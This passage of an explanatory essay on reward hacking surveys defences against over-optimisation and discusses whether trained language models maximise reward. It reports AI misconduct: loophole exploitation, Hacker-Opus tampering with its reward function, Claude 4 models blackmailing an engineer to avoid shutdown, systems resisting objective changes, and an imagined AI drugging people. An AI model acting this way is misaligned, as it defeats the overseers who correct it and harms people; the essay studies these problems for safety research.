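In Gans's example, moderate optimisation gives the best results. Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result, which they call Goldilocks' law. They start from the best policies available to an agent that knows nothing about its environment or what people want. Suppose some of these policies may turn out better than others. Then, however few bits of information the designer can supply, some proxy containing no more than that many bits does better than no optimisation, provided it is optimised gently enough under a KL penalty. Their earlier theorem implies that maximising such a proxy without restraint leads to catastrophe,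 so the best amount of optimisation lies in between.

A short calculation shows why gentle optimisation can help. When the penalty is very strong, the change in average true utility is approximately

(1/*λ*) × the covariance of proxy and true utility under the baseline.

If the proxy and true utility tend to rise together in ordinary behaviour, the first small step of optimisation is an improvement. But in Cross and colleagues' example of the two trains, the covariance is −0.01, so even slight optimisation lowers average true utility.

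The law is less useful in practice than its name suggests. It guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, not that a given proxy is suitable, and the guaranteed improvement may be tiny. It also does not identify the right value of *λ*. However, the claim that gentle optimisation can help does not rely on the catastrophe theorem's doubtful assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent. Marklund and colleagues accept that constraining an agent also limits how much good it can do, and they consider reducing the risk without this sacrifice an open problem.

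### Knowing when to stop

Developers can also restrain an optimiser by ending training before the proxy reaches its maximum, but it is difficult to choose when to stop. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop from their geometric picture, in which each policy is a point and each reward function is a direction. To use the rule, the developer has to know an upper bound *θ* on the angle between the true reward's direction and the proxy's.

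The proxy rises at its full rate while training moves straight in the proxy's direction, and more slowly once training reaches a limit and has to turn. A step at an angle *φ* to the proxy's direction raises the proxy at cos *φ* times its full rate. If *φ* + *θ* is more than 90 degrees, or equivalently cos *φ* < sin *θ*, that step would lower some true reward within an angle *θ* of the proxy. So the rule is to stop as soon as the proxy's rate of increase drops below sin *θ* times its full rate.

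The cleaning robot's proxy, described earlier, counts quick sweeps and thorough cleans equally, although people value only thorough cleans. The angle between the proxy and the true reward is 45 degrees, so the robot should stop optimising when the proxy rises at less than 71% of its full rate. Once the robot's hours are all in use, replacing thorough cleans with sweeps raises the proxy at only 32% of that rate. The robot therefore stops optimising at three sweeps and three thorough cleans a day, just before the true reward would start to fall.

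The rule can also stop too soon. If the proxy counts a thorough clean as 2.1 sweeps, the angle is about 25 degrees, and the rule stops the robot at about 3.4 thorough cleans a day. Further training would have raised this to 4.5, the best possible result. But further training would have been bad for people who valued sweeps and thorough cleans equally, and their reward is also within 25 degrees of this proxy. The rule guards against a fall in any possible true reward within the angle, so it stops even when most of these rewards would still rise.

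Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in the same small artificial worlds where they had measured over-optimisation. The rule prevented every drop in true reward, but on average it lost 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of world. The loss was smaller when the proxy was more accurate. They recommend the method mainly for cases where avoiding over-optimisation is essential.

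The rule's safety depends on the estimate of the angle *θ*. Overestimating it only makes training stop earlier than necessary, but underestimating it can, in the worst case, allow as much damage as unrestrained optimisation. Developers might estimate *θ* from the amount of data behind a reward model, or from an expensive but reliable evaluation such as expert judgement. The rule also requires an estimate of how often a policy takes each action in each state, which is resource-intensive and noisy in a large environment.

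A simpler approach, which Neth calls "chill optimization", is to watch what happens and stop when things get worse. This requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling, not its exact value. Neth objects that even this can be hard to know when some of what people value cannot be measured and the effects of optimisation may be delayed. A decline may also have another cause, such as a natural disaster, in which case stopping would end useful optimisation. Improvements from outside causes could also hide damage that the optimiser is doing.

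In the recommender system from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, true utility falls by only half a point from its peak as the proxy climbs from 10 to 12 on the route described earlier. A survey with an error of one point could easily miss that decline. Missing it would do little harm at this stage, but most of the damage is still to come. Stopping late does the most harm when damage builds up before anyone can measure it. Stopping also requires a system that lets people switch it off. Neth notes that this may not be guaranteed, though he thinks it is probably an easier problem than writing an ideal proxy.

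### Staying where the proxy is reliable

Laidlaw and colleagues base their safeguard on their definition of reward hacking, which requires the proxy to have a positive correlation *r* with the true reward under a base policy. They expect a reward model to meet this condition if it generalises well to answers like those it was trained on. Nothing limits its error on other answers, so the natural defence is to keep the agent close to situations where the correlation holds.

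The usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions, but a series of ordinary-looking actions can lead to a very unusual state. Suppose a human driver stopped on an on-ramp has a 10% chance of setting off again each second, and a trained controller has a 1% chance. The KL divergence is only 0.07 nats per decision, yet after a minute the controller has a 55% chance of still being stopped, compared with 0.2% for the human. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise differences in the *occupancy measure*, the share of time a policy spends in each state, or taking each action in each state. For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, it makes no difference whether the penalty compares action probabilities or occupancy measures, provided the whole answer is treated as a single action.

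They also replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence. If *p* and *b* are the shares of time that the new policy and the base policy spend in each state, then

χ² = Σ *p*²/*b* − 1.

Because χ² divergence squares the probability ratio between the two policies, it heavily penalises visits to states that are rare under the base policy. A policy that spends 1% of its time in a state that the base policy visits one-millionth of the time has a χ² divergence of about 100, but a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. If the proxy's error has a standard deviation of *σ* under the base policy, the average error can change by at most *σ*√χ², whatever the shape of the error's tail.

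The training objective is the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². The multiple is proportional to √(1 − *r*²), so it shrinks as the proxy improves and is zero for a perfect proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties of this kind in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in RLHF. Penalising differences in occupancy led to better true reward in all of them. In some settings, it was hard to tune an action penalty to prevent hacking while still allowing a worthwhile improvement. Results with chi-squared divergence were also less sensitive to the strength of the penalty than those with KL divergence, and the true reward was often higher.

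### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, treat the true reward as unknown. For each policy, they find the reward function that gives it the lowest score among those that have correlation *r* with the proxy under the base policy. They then train the agent to maximise this worst-case score.

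The worst case has an exact formula. Rescale both rewards so that under the base policy they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The true reward is then *r* times the proxy plus √(1 − *r*²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. If optimisation raises the average proxy reward to *P*, the true reward improves by at least

*rP* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *P*²).

The first term is the improvement predicted by the correlation. The second is the most that the remainder could fall, given how far the policy has moved. With *r* = 0.8, a policy that reaches *P* = 1 at a χ² of 1.5 is guaranteed to improve the true reward by about 0.4 standard deviations. One that reaches *P* = 2 at a χ² of 25 scores twice as high on the proxy, but could leave the true reward more than one standard deviation lower than before.

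The guarantee does not cover states that the base policy never visits, because the correlation is measured only on states it does visit. Liu and colleagues found that agents trained with Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's method sometimes visited states outside that range. The method estimates occupancy with a second network that learns to distinguish the trained policy's behaviour from the base policy's, and the original version trained this network too little. Training it more thoroughly sharply reduced these visits and improved the original method too.

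Optimising for the worst case over every reward correlated with the proxy can make an agent too cautious, since many of those rewards are absurd. Liu and colleagues therefore offer a second version of their method for cases where the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commuting time and acceleration, but the weights are unknown. Designers can also use the worst-case weights to see which feature a policy is most likely to sacrifice.

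In five test environments, the general method had the best average worst-case reward and stayed competitive on the true reward. This comparison somewhat favours it, because it was trained to maximise worst-case reward. A fairer test used 1,000 sampled sets of possible weights at each of several correlation levels in the traffic and pandemic simulations. Both new methods had higher and steadier average rewards than the older one. The version with known features lost some of its advantage when the test included features it had not seen in training, so it cannot fully protect an unmentioned feature.

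Developers have to choose *r*. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, choosing values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. This method does not require the true reward, but it does not measure the real correlation either, and the guarantee fails if the chosen value is too high. People could estimate *r* by judging a sample of behaviour that already occurs, whereas estimating Karwowski and colleagues' angle would also require judging behaviour that no policy has yet shown.

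### Limits on impact

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that over-optimisation disappears from their model if the optimiser must keep the unmentioned features at their starting values. The designer defines the proxy as true utility with the unmentioned features fixed at those values. The proxy therefore equals true utility in every state the optimiser can reach under this constraint, so raising the proxy also raises true utility.

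In the recommender, this means holding diversity and community well-being at 6. Revenue and engagement quality can then rise from 2 to 3.74 each, which uses up the idle resources. True utility rises from 16 to 19.5, close to the maximum of 20, whereas unrestricted optimisation ends at 14.1.

The utility forgone depends on the starting point. If the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), it has no idle resources, and holding the last two features at 7 rules out any improvement. True utility stays at 16, although a better allocation would again reach 20. The proof also assumes that the designer has the right exchange rates between the mentioned features.

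Nobody has a list of the features the objective leaves out, and Neth adds that people may be unable to measure them. Researchers have therefore tried to limit how much the AI changes the world in general. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a 2017 proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to heavily penalise the AI for making the world differ from how it would have been if the AI had never existed.

If a system has to keep every feature of the world at its starting value, it must also counteract changes that it did not cause, which gives it a reason to control whatever might disturb the world. Comparing the world with one in which the AI never existed avoids this, but somebody then has to predict that other world. With either comparison, somebody also has to decide how much each change counts in a general penalty. A robot that moves boxes disturbs the dust on the floor and may break a vase. For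 the penalty to protect the vase but allow the robot to disturb the dust, somebody has to specify that the vase matters more, and the same goes for all the other objects that nobody thought to mention.

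## Correcting the objective as its faults appear

Restraining the optimiser does not fix the proxy. People can also repair the proxy itself, but they seldom find its gaps in advance, so most repairs come after an optimiser has exploited one. The simplest repair is to forbid the behaviour that exploited the gap.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

A prohibition lowers the score of the options it covers and leaves all other scores unchanged. The optimiser then moves to the highest-scoring option that remains. That option often resembles the forbidden one, because whatever made the forbidden one score well tends to make similar options score well too. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem the *nearest unblocked strategy*.

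Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. After an upgrade, it also considers giving people heroin. The programmers notice the plan in time and add a 100-point penalty for it, so the AI turns to cocaine, and then to inventing a drug not on the banned list. When the ban covers all drugs the AI forces on people, it plans to pay humans to administer them, and later to run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After one more penalty, it goes back to taking out the rubbish, and the problem seems solved. Eventually the AI becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and finds that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

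Every patch in this story works until the search improves. Good behaviour after a patch therefore shows only that the optimiser has not found another exploit that scores higher than the best legitimate option. Broader prohibitions cover more exploits, but they also rule out things people want. For example, the programmers have to word their ban on drugs so that it does not shut down the better parts of psychiatric hospitals.

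Patching can work when there are few enough options to check. In noughts and crosses, a programmer who bans the centre square can check every other square for unwanted substitutes. Chess has too many positions to check, but a chess program needs no such patches because its programmers can define checkmate exactly. Patching becomes difficult when there are too many options to list and nobody can define the goal exactly. Arbital therefore recommends listing the permitted kinds of strategy instead of the forbidden ones.

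One commenter on the article replied that reasonable people would not build a system to maximise a goal minus a list of exceptions, because such a design is hopeless for many other reasons. That may be true of a finished system with full control over its actions, but developers do patch training rewards, as OpenAI did for the reward hacks it had detected.

### Loopholes in simulated regulations

Legislators also tend to close a loophole only after somebody has used it. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) studied this process experimentally by building 72 simulated settings, each with a regulation and a way to score points under it. Thirty-two of them recreate real rules, such as those on airline tickets and insider trading, as they stood before regulators closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain invented rules with planted loopholes, and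 the last 20 move those invented rules into fictional worlds.

In each round, the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B reads the regulation, the scoring rules and all the patches so far, then writes plans for scoring well. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes. A second language model translates each plan into actions from a list that the first model never sees, and calculates the score using fixed rules. Plans that violate a patch earn no reward, while plans that beat the previous best score earn extra. Reinforcement learning then updates the first model. The system also turns every successful exploit into a new plain-language patch for the next round.

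In the 32 historical settings, the trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that regulators had closed. Liu, Mou and colleagues compared this rate with those of three methods that generated the same number of plans without training the model.

| Method | Known loopholes rediscovered | Strategies that matched a known loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, with patches | 61% | 91% |
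| A single large batch of plans, without patches | 54% | 84% |
| Evolutionary search over prompts | 53% | 79% |
| Repeated prompting, with patches | 43% | 79% |

Training therefore added only about seven percentage points to what the untrained model found in one large batch. It gave no advantage in the settings with planted loopholes, where the trained model found 52% in both the invented and the fictional versions, and the best alternative found 52% in the invented version and 61% in the fictional one. The untrained model evidently already had much of the ability to find loopholes.

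Memory may explain some of this, since the historical loopholes are public knowledge, but it can't explain all of it, because every method also found more than half of the loopholes in the fictional worlds. The percentages also depend on a language model that judged which strategies matched which loopholes. Its judgements matched those of human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled pairs, but Liu, Mou and colleagues warn that it may give broad strategies too much credit. One airline plan matched nine of the ten known loopholes. It combined "hidden-city" tickets, where the traveller skips the last leg of a longer but cheaper journey, with advice to take only carry-on luggage and leave frequent-flyer accounts off the booking.

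Liu, Mou and colleagues ran five historical settings for 100 rounds instead of 10, and the model found between 12 and 65 different loopholes in each. Many patches banned the visible form of an exploit but not the mechanism behind it, so later plans complied with the wording and did much the same thing. Even so, scores peaked early and then declined in most of the settings, and in four of the five the pass rate for new plans was zero in the final round. Patching seems to have reduced the gains from exploitation without removing the underlying faults.

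Harsher penalties achieved less. Multiplying every penalty in the scoring rules by 20 delayed the first successful exploit but hardly changed how many known loopholes the model eventually found. Increasing a penalty doesn't change the score of a plan that avoids triggering it.

One of the historical settings is American regulation of generic drugs, where the real patches came in a sequence much like Arbital's. A drug company could once delay a cheaper competitor by 30 months with a patent lawsuit, and then do so again. Congress limited this to one delay per application in 2003. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that another tactic, paying the competitor to stay off the market, could be challenged under antitrust law. Bills against a third tactic, moving patients to a slightly altered version of the drug, had still not passed in 2026. The simulated model used these tactics in the same order.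 This is one case, and the model may have read about the history, but it shows how three quite different actions can serve the same end.

Patches can only cover exploits that somebody notices. When Liu, Mou and colleagues asked the trained model to review its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative.

### Replacing the proxy at regular intervals

People can change the objective before an exploit occurs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model of limited resources so that people inspect the state of the world at regular intervals. Each time, they switch the system off, keep its current proxy or give it a new one.

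Without further assumptions, correcting the objective this way doesn't guarantee any gain. A system could destroy a huge amount of an unmentioned feature for a tiny gain in a mentioned one. In the recommender example, it might wipe out content diversity for a fraction of a cent in revenue. The proxy score would rise, and the damage would be done before the first inspection. The best people can guarantee against such a system is a gain of zero, by switching it off immediately.

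Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is *efficient*, meaning roughly that it changes nothing without need. A state is efficiently reachable if no other feasible state scores at least as high on the proxy while keeping every feature at least as close to its starting value and at least one feature closer. An efficient recommender still cuts diversity, but only to gain more revenue or engagement quality, and only after it has used up any idle resources.

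The designers then choose the features with the highest sensitivity, which is the true utility gained per unit of resource. The proxy is true utility with all the other features fixed at their current values. By Theorem 3, if every feature in the proxy has strictly higher sensitivity than every feature outside it, then any efficiently reachable state near the current one that raises the proxy also raises true utility. The proof assumes that each additional unit of a feature adds no more utility than the last and takes no fewer resources.

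This is because the trades the system would make near its current state all raise utility. Suppose the recommender has reached (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6), where the numbers stand for revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being. One unit of resource is worth about 0.13 points of utility in revenue and 0.08 in diversity. An efficient system wastes none of the resource it moves from diversity to revenue or quality, so the first unit adds about 0.05 points. The gain shrinks with each further unit and reaches zero when all four features equal 5. Beyond that point the same trades reduce utility, and people have to replace the proxy or switch the system off.

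The inspections must therefore be frequent enough that the system can't leave the safe neighbourhood between one and the next. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true utility keeps rising under this condition, which turns Wiener's warning about machines that act faster than people can step in into a limit on the system's speed. The limit tightens as the system succeeds, because the neighbourhood shrinks when the sensitivities approach one another.

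Regular updates can still stop short of the best state. Suppose the designers can include at most two features in a proxy, and the recommender is at (4, 4, 4, 7.21). True utility is 19.21, and the maximum is 20. Revenue, quality and diversity are tied for the highest sensitivity, so any proxy with two features leaves out at least one of them. If the proxy contained revenue and quality, the system might take resources from diversity instead of from well-being, which has more than it should.

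Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell solve this by also requiring the system to hold constant every feature the proxy leaves out. At each update, the designers put the most sensitive and the least sensitive feature in the proxy. The system can then only move resources between those two features or add idle resources to them.

| Features in the proxy | State afterwards | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | (4, 4, 4, 7.21) | 19.21 |
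| Revenue and well-being | (5.83, 4, 4, 5.83) | 19.66 |
| Quality and revenue | (5, 5, 4, 5.83) | 19.83 |
| Diversity and well-being | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

In this case three updates are enough. In general the process converges to the best feasible state, because any remaining difference between two sensitivities allows another improvement.

### What regular updates demand

Two of the three updates in the table put well-being in the proxy, although the designers had left it out because it was hard to measure. Neth makes this his main objection. Different states call for different features, so people must in principle be able to measure all of them. They must also know each feature's sensitivity, which requires measuring true utility. And somebody has to keep the unmentioned features constant, even if nobody can measure them. Neth asks why people who could do all this would use a proxy at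 all. He adds that the result relies on compactness, which excludes any utility function with a floor.

The objection is strongest against the version that reaches the optimum. Theorem 3 requires less information, especially if the proxy contains a single feature, because the designers then only have to know which feature is most sensitive and don't need any exchange rates. A government that cannot write down a formula for welfare might still know that its hospitals need the next million more than its roads do. But the chosen feature must itself be measurable, and the theorem guarantees improvement only if the system is efficient. Neth accepts that changing the proxy over time can sometimes prevent the damage.

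The scheme also works only if the system accepts its new objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state that the system must not hinder people's ability to adjust the proxy, but they simply assume this in their model. A capable system that maximises its current proxy has a reason to resist the change, because pursuing a different proxy would usually lower its score on the current one. Neth mentions some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though he thinks it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

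### Reading the stated objective as evidence

A system has less reason to resist correction if it treats its stated objective as an uncertain guide to what people want. The commenter on Arbital's article reached a related conclusion: people who can't explicitly define what they want to maximise need a system that doesn't maximise an explicit definition.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose a way to do this. Designers usually write a reward function with particular situations in mind and check that it works there. The reward they choose is therefore good evidence about what they want in those situations, and poor evidence about anything else. *Inverse reward design* is the problem of working back from the stated reward to the true one. It assumes that

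P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ e^(*β* × *V*),

where *V* is the true reward that a robot would earn in the training environment by pursuing the stated one, and *β* expresses how skilled the designer is. With a prior over possible true rewards, Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each.

The main example is a robot that has to reach a target. Its designer, Alice, expects only dirt paths and grass, so she rewards reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. Then the robot comes to a field of lava. Alice's reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that took it literally would drive straight across. But there was no lava in training, so a reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour during training. Alice's choice of reward therefore gives the robot no information about lava, and its probabilities for different lava penalties remain the same as in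 its prior.

A robot that is uncertain about the reward for crossing lava may still cross it. Suppose the robot thinks rewards of −10, 0 and +10 for crossing are equally likely, and a detour reduces its reward by 2. Crossing is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximised its expected reward would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead make the robot choose the route whose worst plausible reward is highest, so it takes the detour.

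In tests on simulated maps with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards, the robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a direct indicator for each type of terrain. The method also handled a form of reward hacking in which two sensors gave matching readings throughout training, but then one registered a new type of square as the target and the other registered it as grass. Alice's stated reward relied on one sensor, but a reward that relied on the other would have worked equally well in training, so the robot went to a target that both sensors registered.

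In a more realistic test, the robot had 50 raw measurements of each square and no indicator for lava. It still avoided lava well when the stated reward was a function of those measurements. All the methods did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it would lava, and they expect that it will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. Designers can also supply more evidence by writing a separate reward for each of several environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) treats each reward as an observation and combines them, which reduced the designers' work and improved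 the results. Correcting the robot this way is more useful than banning one route through the lava, which leaves the neighbouring routes open, because a reward written for a map with lava changes the robot's estimate of lava's value on every later map.

### Assistance games

Inverse reward design infers the intended objective from a reward that somebody has already written. In an *assistance game*, the machine keeps learning from people while it acts. The person and the machine share a reward that only the person knows, so the machine has to infer it from what the person does. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell introduced this idea in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In 2017 they used a simple case, the off-switch game, to explain why such a machine might let people switch it off.

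Suppose a machine estimates that an action has an 80% chance of gaining a person 10 points and a 20% chance of losing them 20. Acting immediately is worth 4 points on average. The machine could instead propose the action and let the person stop it with an off switch. If the person knows what the action is worth and stops it only when it is harmful, this is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points on average. The machine therefore does better by leaving the off switch alone, even without a separate instruction to do so.

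Human mistakes weaken the incentive. If the person makes the wrong decision a fraction *m* of the time, waiting is worth 8 − 12*m*, so it beats acting immediately only if *m* is below one third. The incentive also disappears as the machine becomes certain. If it were sure that the action was worth 10 points, the person's decision could only reduce the expected result.

Neth doubts that learning people's preferences is any easier than writing a good proxy. Under the standard axioms of decision theory, knowing everything about somebody's preferences amounts to knowing their utility function. A machine in an assistance game can still be useful without complete knowledge, but it needs to be uncertain about the right things, so that it asks or waits when its estimate is likely to be wrong.

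The robot's uncertainty helps only if the true objective, or something close to it, is among its hypotheses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this point about their own method. If the robot recorded each type of terrain as amounts of red, green and blue, and considered only rewards that were weighted sums of the three, probably none of its hypotheses would fit what Alice wanted. The method in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) likewise needs a prior over the possible true rewards, so somebody has to decide in advance which rewards count as possible.

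An error in that decision can bring back the original problem. Suppose the action in the off-switch game really costs the person 20 points, but the machine's two hypotheses value it at +10 and +2. Both favour acting, so the machine calculates no benefit from waiting. If the person reaches for the switch, the machine can only treat this as a mistake. Further evidence does not correct the error, because Bayes' rule only shifts probability between +10 and +2 and never adds −20 as a possibility.

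## Does the argument apply to trained AI models?

The theorems about proxies describe an optimiser that pursues a fixed objective as far as it can. Applying them to a trained language model requires three more premises. The model must maximise some objective, or at least act as if it did. That objective must leave out or misjudge something important. The model must also gain power faster than people can correct its objective. Each premise has serious critics, some of whom accept the theorems.

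### Whether a trained model maximises anything

Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as producing agents that maximise reward. A well-known objection from 2022 is that this misunderstands what reward does. In the simplest version of the algorithms that developers use on language models, taking an action *a* in a situation *s* changes the network's weights *θ* by

Δ*θ* = *η* × *R* × ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*).

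Here *R* is the reward that followed, *η* is a small step size, and *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model gave to the action. The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely, and the reward only sets how far they move. A high reward makes the model more likely to repeat the action, but nothing in the formula makes reward the model's goal.

Suppose people train a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever processing led the robot to do that, such as recognising litter and reaching for it. The robot may later work out what the button does, but it has never pressed the button, so training has never strengthened pressing it. If the robot has come to want tidy floors, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would change what the robot wants. Supporters of the objection compare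 this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants without making that their main aim.

Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanied reward. If the exit of a maze is the only red object in it, a model gets the same training score whether its goal is to get reward, reach the exit or touch red things.

The objection is sound, but it doesn't rule out reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from *reward-seeking*, which means reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on it. The boat that circled in *Coast Runners* hacked its reward without any concept of reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking it. For example, it might consider hard-coding the answers to some tests, decide that a grader would probably notice, and write honest code instead.

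A training run is an optimiser whether or not the model it produces is one, so gaps in the reward matter either way. Training can reinforce only exploits that the model happens to try. But a model that plans for a high score can look for new exploits after training ends, and the most serious warnings are about such models.

Defenders of the 2022 objection now take reward-seeking more seriously. They originally pictured a robot that learns about reward late, after it has acquired other aims. But a language model has read about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. In preliminary work, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents discussing whether Claude tends to reward hack, without demonstrating it, could raise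 or lower how often a model did so.

The strongest evidence of reward-seeking comes from Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew were hackable. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, was willing to tamper with its own reward function. While misbehaving, it wrote of a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score.

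Such statements are not conclusive, because a model that writes "to get a high reward, I should do this" may be using "reward" as shorthand for doing well, or imitating text about AI from its training data. A cleaner test would make the model choose between doing the task without reward and getting the reward without doing the task. But Hacker-Opus acted on its stated aim over long sequences of steps, which is hard to explain if "reward" was only shorthand. Qi and colleagues deliberately kept flawed environments that developers normally try to fix, and they consider the result a plausible example of what ordinary training might produce if developers didn't try to fix them.

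Some misconduct by language models has little to do with maximising, so a theorem about maximisers does not explain it. In a 2025 test, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether flawed rewards had taught the models to do this, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of ordinary chats. In an unfamiliar situation where it could act by itself, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in such stories. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

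### A second gap, between the objective and the model

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, also deny that training simply installs its objective in a model, but they find this alarming. They call the belief that a trained model satisfies its objective the *Objective Satisfaction Assumption*. The shortfall from the best possible result is a sum of three errors, none of which can be negative:

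- *Approximation error* arises because a network of limited size cannot represent the ideal function exactly.
- *Estimation error* arises because training uses a limited sample of the situations the model will meet.
- *Optimisation error* arises because training stops before it finds the best network available.

The assumption holds only if all three errors are zero, and in practice none is. Estimation error is the most harmful because it changes what the model learns as well as how well it learns it. For instance, a network trained to recognise insects from natural photographs may learn to rely on the leaves behind them, and then fail when an insect sits on something else. So even if a designer wrote down true utility perfectly, the trained model could still pursue something different.

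The errors are almost certainly above zero, but they may still be small. A chess program that misplays one position in a million also violates the assumption. Optimisation error can even help, because a model that stops short of the proxy's maximum may never reach the point where true utility falls. Maier and colleagues themselves suggest stopping training early.

The critics who say that reward is not the model's goal conclude that developers should worry less about finding an objective that is safe to maximise and more about what each reward reinforces, while Maier and colleagues conclude that developers have to worry about both.

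### Whether one omission can ruin everything

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) argues in *Value is Fragile* that a future that does not inherit human values in detail will contain almost nothing of worth, and that losing a single component of those values can be enough to cause this. If he is right, a system that maximises an imperfect objective could do great harm even if the objective leaves out only a small part of what humans value.

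Yudkowsky's first example is boredom. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feelings people enjoy, but not what the feelings are about. It would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third might make real discoveries but place no value on experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky is unsure whether such a mind is possible. He claims that more than one value would be fatal to leave out, though not that every value would be.

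The thesis is partly about how features combine to make true utility. In the recommender example, true utility was the sum of four features, and maximising only two of them lowered it from its best value of 20 to 14.1. If true utility were the product of the four features, the best state would still be (5, 5, 5, 5), with a value of 625, but the proxy maximiser would still end at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), with a value of 0. A lot of one good can make up for the absence of another in a sum but not in a product. Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive to the extent that human values work like a product.

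Values that are fragile in this way could still tolerate other kinds of error. *On the fragility of values* argues that they are fairly robust once they are completely specified. Suppose *U* is the complete utility function and the AI maximises *U* + *W*, where *W* is an unwanted term between 0 and 1. The AI can then lose at most one unit of *U*, because *W* can't make up for a larger loss. The same reasoning shows that a proxy is safe if its error is small in every state. Leaving out boredom is a different kind of error, because in some states it makes the proxy's error nearly as large as all the value at stake.

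A reply in the discussion of that essay points out that things get produced without anybody maximising them, as the modern economy produces a great deal of carbon dioxide. An AI might likewise produce variety or knowledge as a by-product. *Value is Fragile* contains an answer to this for the case of boredom. A maximiser that did not value novelty would explore only for as long as exploring helped it find better options, then repeat the best one it had found.

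### Whether training instils the right values anyway

Yudkowsky wrote before anyone had trained a large language model on human writing. Such a model learns in detail what people value without anyone listing the features. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes how this has changed some researchers' minds. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who co-wrote *Catastrophic Goodhart*, left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough. He says models now understand human values "fairly innately" after training on human data.

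Maier and colleagues argue that far more functions fit the training data than behave ideally everywhere, so a model that did well in training will still go wrong on some inputs. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope have criticised counting arguments of this kind. Far more functions fit a set of training photographs and fail on new ones than succeed on both, so the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never generalise. They do generalise, because training strongly favours some functions over others. A model's behaviour on new inputs therefore depends on which functions training favours, and Belrose and Pope expect it to favour benign ones.

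The objection defeats any argument that relies on counting alone, but it does not establish which values training favours. Maier and colleagues point out that networks tend to learn simple functions, and that the same tendency produces shortcuts like using the leaves behind the insects. Errors in a model's values may also be harder to correct than errors in its skills. A false belief about chemistry tends to be exposed when the model's plans fail, but a model with slightly wrong aims can still carry out its plans successfully, so nothing prompts a correction.

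A model can also understand what people want without acting on it. Baum (2026) observes in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that a model may explain a safety rule well when asked, then fail to apply it when about to launch an unauthorised cyberattack. The reward can teach the model to treat the rule as an obstacle, when it should be evidence of what people intend.

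In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents discussing a *model spec*, a statement of how a model should behave, and then trained them on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which spec the documents discussed. This suggests that good examples do not reliably lead to good values, though developers can also influence a model's values by choosing the documents.

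### How far cheating spreads

A gap in one coding exercise would matter little if the model learned only to cheat at that exercise. The premise that gaps are dangerous therefore depends partly on how far the effects spread, and the experiments have produced conflicting results on this.

In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, and its behaviour became worse in general. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model advised a bored user to try random expired medicines and chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Yudkowsky was among those who thought it might be very good news, because good behaviour might spread from a few examples just as easily.

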